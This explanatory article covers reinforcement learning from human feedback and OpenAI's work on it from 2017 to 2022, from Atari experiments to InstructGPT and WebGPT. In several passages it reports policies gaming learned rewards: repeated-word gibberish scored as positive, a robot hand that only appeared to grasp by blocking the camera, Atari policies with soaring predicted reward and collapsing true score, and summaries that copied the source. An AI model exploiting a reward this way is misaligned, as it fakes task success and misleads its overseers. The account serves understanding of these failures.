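# OpenAI's adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback and the academic research that followed

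## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. A separate model learns from those judgements to predict what people will approve of. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. OpenAI began investing in the method in 2017 and used it in 2022 for ChatGPT and its forerunner, InstructGPT.

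Few people studied RLHF in 2017, but by 2024 it was a crowded academic field. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues had already called it "rapidly growing" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). There are three competing explanations for why academics took it up. The results view is that published experiments had shown that it worked. The access view is that public data, downloadable models and free software put the experiments within reach of a university group. The salience view is that ChatGPT had made the subject famous, fundable and useful for a career. All three may be partly true, but they imply different obstacles to earlier academic work, and what those obstacles were depends on what is needed to run the method.

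In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward. This is easy for a board game but very hard for a household robot, an example given by Kaufmann and colleagues. They also describe how programs find loopholes in badly written rules and collect reward without doing the task. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question either. In RLHF, a neural network learns the rule from people's choices.

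### From continuing text to answering questions

The process starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It continues a question as if it were the start of a document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions like it, because questions on the web often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, includes real examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 175 billion parameters. When asked the purpose of a certain list in a short computer program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as in an exam paper, and stopped.

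A base model often contains the knowledge needed to answer a question even when it responds poorly. GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. When Lambert gave a large base model from Meta the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts. A user can get better responses from a base model by putting a few worked examples before the question, but most users of an assistant will not do that.

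In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains on them with the same next-word objective as in pretraining. The training loss usually excludes the prompt, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers, going through the data 16 times.

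This step gets the format right, but each example shows only one acceptable answer, not whether a different answer would have been nearly as good, better, or dangerous. It also needs people who can write the answers. Lambert argues that for most prompts it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The remaining two steps take advantage of that difference.

### Learning a score from comparisons

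In the next step, people judge answers that the model itself has written. OpenAI tried having them give each answer a mark out of ten early on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that two competent labelers would use the scale differently, that marks could bunch around 7 and 8, and that a labeler's standards drifted as the model's output changed. Comparing answers avoids most of these problems, and in tests on artificial tasks comparisons were almost as informative as marks. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts produced a much larger number of comparisons.

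These records of prompt, answers and verdict are preference data. To turn them into a score, OpenAI and most of its successors used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if the gap is 2 points, and 95% if it is 3. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the answers the contractors wrote had an average score of zero.

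The reward model is a network that produces these scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer, which would normally choose the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair of answers, training computes the probability that the formula assigns to the human's choice and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises its score relative to the other's. Over many thousands of pairs, the network learns which features of a text go with approval, and it can then score answers that no person has read.

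Disagreement among people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models in the same study were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other labelers. The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as noise around one true score per answer. When two groups want different things, that assumption is false, and the score is a blend that may suit neither. OpenAI could seldom have noticed this because, to save money, it had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

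Reward models also need a minimum amount of comparison data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and found that those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Increasing the model's size did not lower that threshold much.

### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned language model becomes the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. It receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, the reward model gives that answer a numerical score, and the episode ends. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this stage, without any human labels.

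OpenAI chose proximal policy optimization (PPO) as its algorithm. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of the words in answers that score above the estimate and lowers it for those that score below. It also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, so a single unusual batch does little damage. The policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

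Without further constraints, this procedure trains the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by training a policy to continue passages from novels in a cheerful way, using a reward from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. The policy learned to continue every passage with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The classifier's training data had not included text of that kind, so its scores for it were meaningless.

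The standard precaution is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that the policy started as. The training objective becomes:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's. It is zero when the two models are identical and large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would almost never give. The number β sets how heavily the KL is penalised. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs calculate this penalty word by word, while the reward is usually given once, at the end of the answer.

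Lambert derives the exact best solution to the objective, which is to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. In a hypothetical example, a prompt has three possible answers, one of which is gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores very high.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
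|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling continuation | 70% | 0 | 46% | 24% | 2% |
| Helpful answer | 29.99% | 2 | 54% | 75% | 49% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 6 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 49% |

With β at 1, a policy that always wrote gibberish would receive a reward of 6 and a KL penalty of 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, for a net reward of −3.2. The untrained model's net reward is 0.6, and the best policy's is about 1.1. Halving β cuts the penalty for pure gibberish to 4.6, which makes its net reward positive, and the best policy then writes gibberish half the time. With no penalty, the best policy would write only gibberish. If β is too high, training barely changes the model.

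Gibberish is an extreme result of over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off and then drops. Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For the simplest method, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the curve was close to d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The curve for reinforcement learning was similar but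 included a logarithm. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores.

In the same experiments, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and PPO's own limit on each update was also slowing the drift in all of their runs. The result is consistent with the gibberish result if the penalty limits the harm from the reward model's errors without correcting them.

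Better data corrects some of them, but with steeply falling returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL allowance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, going from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the gain by only about 40%. Both studies used a model in place of people, whose errors are less regular, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a modest labelling budget probably doesn't leave a group hopelessly behind.

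### What each step costs

Computing power was OpenAI's smallest obstacle. Ouyang and colleagues report the amounts used in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a million billion operations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, fine-tuning on written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. But both steps require a base model, and OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights, the trained parameters that an outsider would need to train it further. Academics therefore had to find or build another model to start from.

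Human comparisons are expensive to collect and become less useful as the model changes. They work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a laboratory cannot expect the same effect from another's data. Lambert, who has run such projects, describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones, and says that groups working in the open could not afford budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. The number of comparisons needed varies widely with the task. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on writing style from 5,000 comparisons but used 60,000 for summarization, and those counts exclude work they paid for but discarded because the labeler was unreliable.

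The steps differ most in how hard they are to engineer. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary language-model training on a small dataset, and fitting a reward model is not much harder. The PPO step uses four networks at once (the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value function) and must generate text during training. It can also be unstable. OpenAI kept its reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. Lambert says reinforcement learning needs far more infrastructure than fine-tuning. Much of the later work tried to remove parts of this process. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a program that checks the answer.

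These costs are the main evidence for the access view. Each fell at a time that can be dated, so if cost was the barrier, academic work should have picked up soon afterwards. But the costs also pose a problem for this view, because a well-funded university laboratory could probably have afforded the 2019 experiments on writing style, which used 5,000 comparisons and a model of 774 million parameters, less than 1/200 the size of GPT-3.

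## OpenAI's early work on human feedback, 2017 to 2020

OpenAI's first RLHF experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. A 2017 attempt to apply the method to language models failed, and the company published no RLHF results on language until 2019. Those results were mixed. By September 2020 it had a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people judged better than those of a conventionally trained model ten times as large.

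### Why OpenAI invested

Paul Christiano, who started full time at OpenAI in 2017 and led much of this work, explained his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the system to take highly rated actions. He wanted to work on the problems he expected simple versions of this approach to have. Some consequences are hard to judge, and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

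Few others were interested in them. Most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017, and many in alignment, thought the basic method would fail first because human judgements cost too much. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much to pay a person to score. Christiano's more ambitious ideas also depended on costly judgements, so they had to wait for a method that needed few of them. He also thought research on problems that RLHF could not solve would be hard to justify before anyone had built RLHF and seen it fail.

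He considered starting with simulated feedback, in which a program answers each comparison by looking up a known reward. Dario Amodei, his manager, convinced him that results from real people would be more compelling.

Christiano published this account in a post in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He was defending the work against critics in AI safety, so he had a reason to stress safety. But OpenAI had given the same motive in 2017. In its blog post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017), it presented the method as a step towards safe AI and invited readers to join its safety team. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave a broader motive, arguing that the work mattered for the capability of language models as well as their safety.

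### Robots and Atari games

OpenAI's first results on human feedback came from a collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Academics had been training programs on people's preferences for years, but on much simpler tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network controls a robot or plays a game.

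Three processes ran at the same time. The policy practised the task and adjusted itself to earn more predicted reward. The software showed a person pairs of clips from this practice, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and the person chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them. A reward model trained on all the answers so far. It scored every moment of play, and the researchers used the sum of these scores for each clip in the Bradley-Terry formula. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random. They trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

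The robot tests covered eight tasks, such as hopping, running and balancing a pole, with 700 human answers for each. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm gave most of the answers. The researchers hid each task's true reward from the policy and used it only to measure success. They also ran the method with simulated answers that always followed the true reward. With 700 simulated answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, and at worst half as efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers were clearly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which proved a useful hint.

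The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected about 5,500 human answers for each. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human feedback beat training the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. An untrained policy steering at random rarely overtakes a car, so it earns almost nothing, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never cleared the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. On most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Training on simulated answers came close to training on the game's own score on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post for general readers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system failed to work at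 all on games like Qbert and Breakout.

Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so luck may account for some of the differences between them.

The saving in human effort is much clearer. On Atari, people compared 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips, about five hours of video from more than 900 hours of play, so they saw less than 1% of what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost $25 in computing, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU), and $36 in labeling if the labelers earned the US minimum wage. A graduate student could have afforded to repeat one run, although developing the method took many.

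The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which a person gave in less than an hour, while the policy practised for about 70 hours in simulation. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, but it produced a less elegant one. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and a driver in the game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so it is weaker evidence of what an outsider could teach.

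People had to keep answering as training went on. When the researchers gathered all the answers at the start, the policy in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Another failure occurred because the labelers could not see what was happening, so more answers would not have helped. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by moving between the object and the camera. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

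*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a second joint study, added recordings of an expert player. The policy first imitated the expert and then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. This method outperformed imitation alone in seven of nine games, and the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Most of the comparisons were simulated, however, and comparisons from human labelers gave clearly worse results in three games and better results in only one. Labelers tended to reward moves that looked like exploration, and the policy then got stuck repeating them.

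Ibarz and colleagues also trained new policies against frozen reward models taken from successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. They found no lasting failure of this kind when people kept labelling during training. With language models, however, labelling throughout a run proved very hard to manage.

### The first results with language

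Christiano had planned to move quickly to language models and to finish in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the transformer, and the results were not promising enough to justify a larger version. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important domain. Both saw RLHF as groundwork for debate and amplification, methods in which AI systems help people judge what they could not judge alone. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while other staff were still developing GPT-2. Christiano later estimated that his schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

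The team's first paper was the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the writing-style tasks, the model continued passages from novels, and labelers working through Scale AI picked the most cheerful, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model was preferred to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. It also won 77% of comparisons with a model trained on the Amazon review classifier, so training on people's choices worked better than training on the classifier. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 made little difference.

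Summaries needed about 60,000 choices, and the results were odd. The table shows how often labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries easily beat those by human writers but lost to a rule that copies the opening of the text. The model had also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble.

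Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the authors checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each source, they judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But accuracy can't explain why labelers also rejected the human-written summaries, which the authors considered accurate and better at conveying the main message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) offers a simpler explanation, that labelers wanted to work fast and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied. Agreement rates support this explanation. Two authors chose the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, while an author and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by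 chance.

RLHF had therefore worked as designed, but the labels did not measure what the researchers wanted. The results would have only partly persuaded an outsider, so the paper gives weak support to the results view.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, and in particular their practice of collecting it during training. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them, and by the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Programming errors could also do damage quickly. One reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Because the penalty was reversed too, the text stayed fluent while the policy learned to produce whatever labelers liked least. OpenAI had instructed labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy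 soon produced only that. The team was asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished.

### Summaries that beat a larger model

OpenAI changed how it collected labels for its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team gathered comparisons in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. The researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, spoke to them on video calls and monitored how often they agreed with the team. On a sample of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

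The team also trained only on Reddit posts, because the first three sentences of a news article already make a good summary. It limited summaries to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and collected 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the posters 61% of the time. For a model about ten times its size, fine-tuned only on the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. For an RLHF model of 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%. Part of that preference was due to length, since labelers liked longer summaries and the model wrote up to the limit, but the figure was still about 65% after a correction for length. Without further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned for news.

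Researchers on summarization usually scored their systems with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the conventionally fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF model. When they selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected with the reward model. The paper therefore gave academics reason to doubt their standard measure and offered the reward model as a better one.

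As the team trained policies harder against an early reward model, people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell. Eventually the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked less. When a 28-year-old man asked in a post whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, an over-trained policy began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

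The labels took thousands of hours of work, and because of the cost, the team never tested a model trained to imitate good summaries written by the same paid labelers. The 61% and 43% figures therefore show that RLHF beat imitation of Reddit users' own summaries, but not whether it would have beaten imitation of carefully written ones.

### What outsiders could download

OpenAI released software with three of the four studies, and its contents determined what other groups could do next.

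| Study | Date of release | Code | Preference data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | August 2017 | Full training system | None listed | None listed |
| Ibarz and colleagues | No software release mentioned in the main text | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | Training code for the smallest GPT-2 | Some of the labels | Smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned |
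| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | Code to run the models | 64,832 comparisons, plus evaluation ratings | 1.3-billion-parameter models |

OpenAI released the RL-Teacher software on 3 August with its post *Gathering human feedback* (2017). The software consisted of a reward model, an example agent and a web page where people could compare clips, and OpenAI said it was under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, later hosted a separate reproduction of the paper, HumanCompatibleAI's *learning-from-human-preferences* (2019). Because the code was free and a run cost about $60, access was not much of a barrier to research on games and robots after the summer of 2017. If few academics took up that version of RLHF, lack of access can't easily explain why.

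OpenAI's code for its 2019 paper on language models, *lm-human-preferences*, could train a reward model and fine-tune a policy against it, but only with labels that the user already had. OpenAI had tested the code only on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, about a sixth of the size of the model used in the main experiments. The released labels compared texts written by the larger model, so they were a poor match for the smaller one.

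The 2020 release was far more useful as a source of data but less so as a guide to training. OpenAI's *summarize from feedback*, a code repository created on 2 September 2020, contains the comparisons and lets users generate summaries and score them with the reward model. OpenAI described the code as for inference, which means running a finished model, so a group that wanted to train its own had to write the PPO stage itself, which was difficult to get right. In 2024, a team that had rebuilt the pipeline from scratch published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which lists more than 20 details that mattered. The team's models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

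Computing requirements also grew, from about one GPU-day for an Atari run in 2017 to about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer in 2020. OpenAI acknowledged that not all researchers had that much computing power. The view that limited access to resources held back outside research is therefore much stronger for language models in 2020 than for games in 2017, although anyone could have trained a small reward model on the freely available comparisons.

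### Changes in the team

The people with practical experience of RLHF soon spread out, mostly among a few companies. Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over his team, called Reflection, which produced the 2020 paper. Amodei, a co-author of all four studies, left to found Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff, including Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers, and Ben Mann, who had helped train the base models for the 2020 paper. In a comment under Christiano's retrospective, one critic wrote that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that it hardly counted because so many of its employees had come from OpenAI. This is one person's impression, but it fits the departures.

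Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work. Jan Leike, who had co-authored the 2017 and 2018 papers while at DeepMind, took over the team. By then some of its members had begun applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2020 paper, came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and built InstructGPT.

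## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2021 to 2022

After the 2020 summarization results, OpenAI's alignment researchers turned to GPT-3, which the company sold access to through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its continuation. As a base model, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike gave the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT answered, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw."

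OpenAI's alignment team wanted models that did what people intended, and customers would pay for such models. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. The company wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

### Training on customers' requests

OpenAI wanted to train on the instructions customers would give in practice, but customers seldom wrote instructions for GPT-3 because it didn't follow them well. So the company first paid contractors to invent some, a few of them based on uses customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI fine-tuned a first model on the contractors' prompts and answers and released it in beta in January 2021. Customers tried it on a test page called the Playground, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what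 they typed. OpenAI removed personal information from these prompts and used at most about 200 from each customer.

These requests supplied most of the data for the later stages, as the counts from Ouyang and colleagues show.

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

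The data was less varied than the first row suggests. Many contractors wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made more than one training prompt from each instruction by choosing different sets of examples.

Of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data, 46% were requests to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were general questions, 11% were requests for ideas and 8% were chat. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

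OpenAI chose its roughly 40 contractors with a test of how well they recognized sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. It told them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, even if a user asked for something harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of a narrow group. Most contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and the customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

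### What the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose requests OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prefix with examples meant to make it follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour competing to write that prefix, and OpenAI used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

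Labelers also preferred outputs from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. This was probably the most important result for academics, because a university group could afford to train a model of that size.

To check whether InstructGPT had only learned its labelers' tastes, OpenAI hired other contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did, but they came from the same two suppliers, so they were not a sample of the public. Customers had written the test prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, which might have favoured the model, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

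InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. In closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, labelers found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. The evidence on general truthfulness is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their detailed results, however, which were based on human judgements, they called the improvement small. They thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scores had overstated the gains.

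When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. On two tests of social bias it did no better than GPT-3, and instructing it to be respectful increased its measured bias. The toxicity results would be expected if training had mainly taught the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

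Ouyang and colleagues suspected that some of InstructGPT's errors came from the labeling. When they asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. They had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to score hedged answers highly. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, though it added that no hard evidence supported them.

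OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with an approach that many academics were taking at the time, which was to fine-tune models on public language tasks rewritten as instructions. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to public datasets favouring tasks that a program can mark easily, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT also had the advantage of training on requests from the same service that supplied the test. No academic group had such requests, so the comparison also showed how much OpenAI gained from having customers.

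### The loss of accuracy on benchmarks

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had done well. Scores fell on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method that made models less capable.

They reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The objective gained a third term:

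expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model) + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets the term's weight. Labelers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the term. Its scores rose on every benchmark where they had fallen and passed GPT-3's on HellaSwag, but they stayed below GPT-3's on DROP, a version of SQuAD and translation.

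A larger KL penalty worked less well. It sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored accuracy on the reading tests. This may be because the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

### What it cost and what OpenAI kept private

Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for requests like their customers', improving the alignment of existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. Training the largest InstructGPT had taken less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3, yet it made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. They wrote that collecting the data had also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 had, but gave no amount. Their argument applies only once someone has paid for the pretraining, which few academics could have afforded.

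The public repository for the InstructGPT paper listed a description of the model, samples of its output on public benchmarks and the instructions given to labelers. Outsiders could not repeat the work, however, because OpenAI did not release the prompts, the contractors' answers and rankings, or the trained models. Privacy may explain why OpenAI withheld customers' prompts, but not why it withheld the prompts that contractors wrote.

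The models that customers used in January 2022 also differed slightly from those in the paper. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had trained them on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later disclosed that this method was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The main text of the announcement had presented RLHF as the core technique, so readers could have assumed that the default models used it. OpenAI first offered customers an instruction model trained with PPO in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, so people who used the API to judge RLHF earlier that year were evaluating models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

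### WebGPT

A separate project led more directly to ChatGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. At each step the model received a text summary of the current state, including the question and part of the open page, and responded with a command to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. The citations made the labelers' work easier because they could compare an answer with its sources instead of researching the subject themselves.

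OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using this browser and about 21,500 comparisons of the model's answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Other contractors, who saw the answers without citations, preferred them to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

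The best system used no reinforcement learning. Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers beat a model that only imitated the demonstrations 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning beat it 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought no significant further gain. Choosing among 64 answers takes a lot of computation for each question, but it needs no further training once the reward model exists. A university group could therefore have used a reward model without getting PPO to work. Nakano and colleagues also released a dataset of their comparisons, so OpenAI was more open with data from this narrow research task than with its customers' requests.

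### Anthropic and DeepMind

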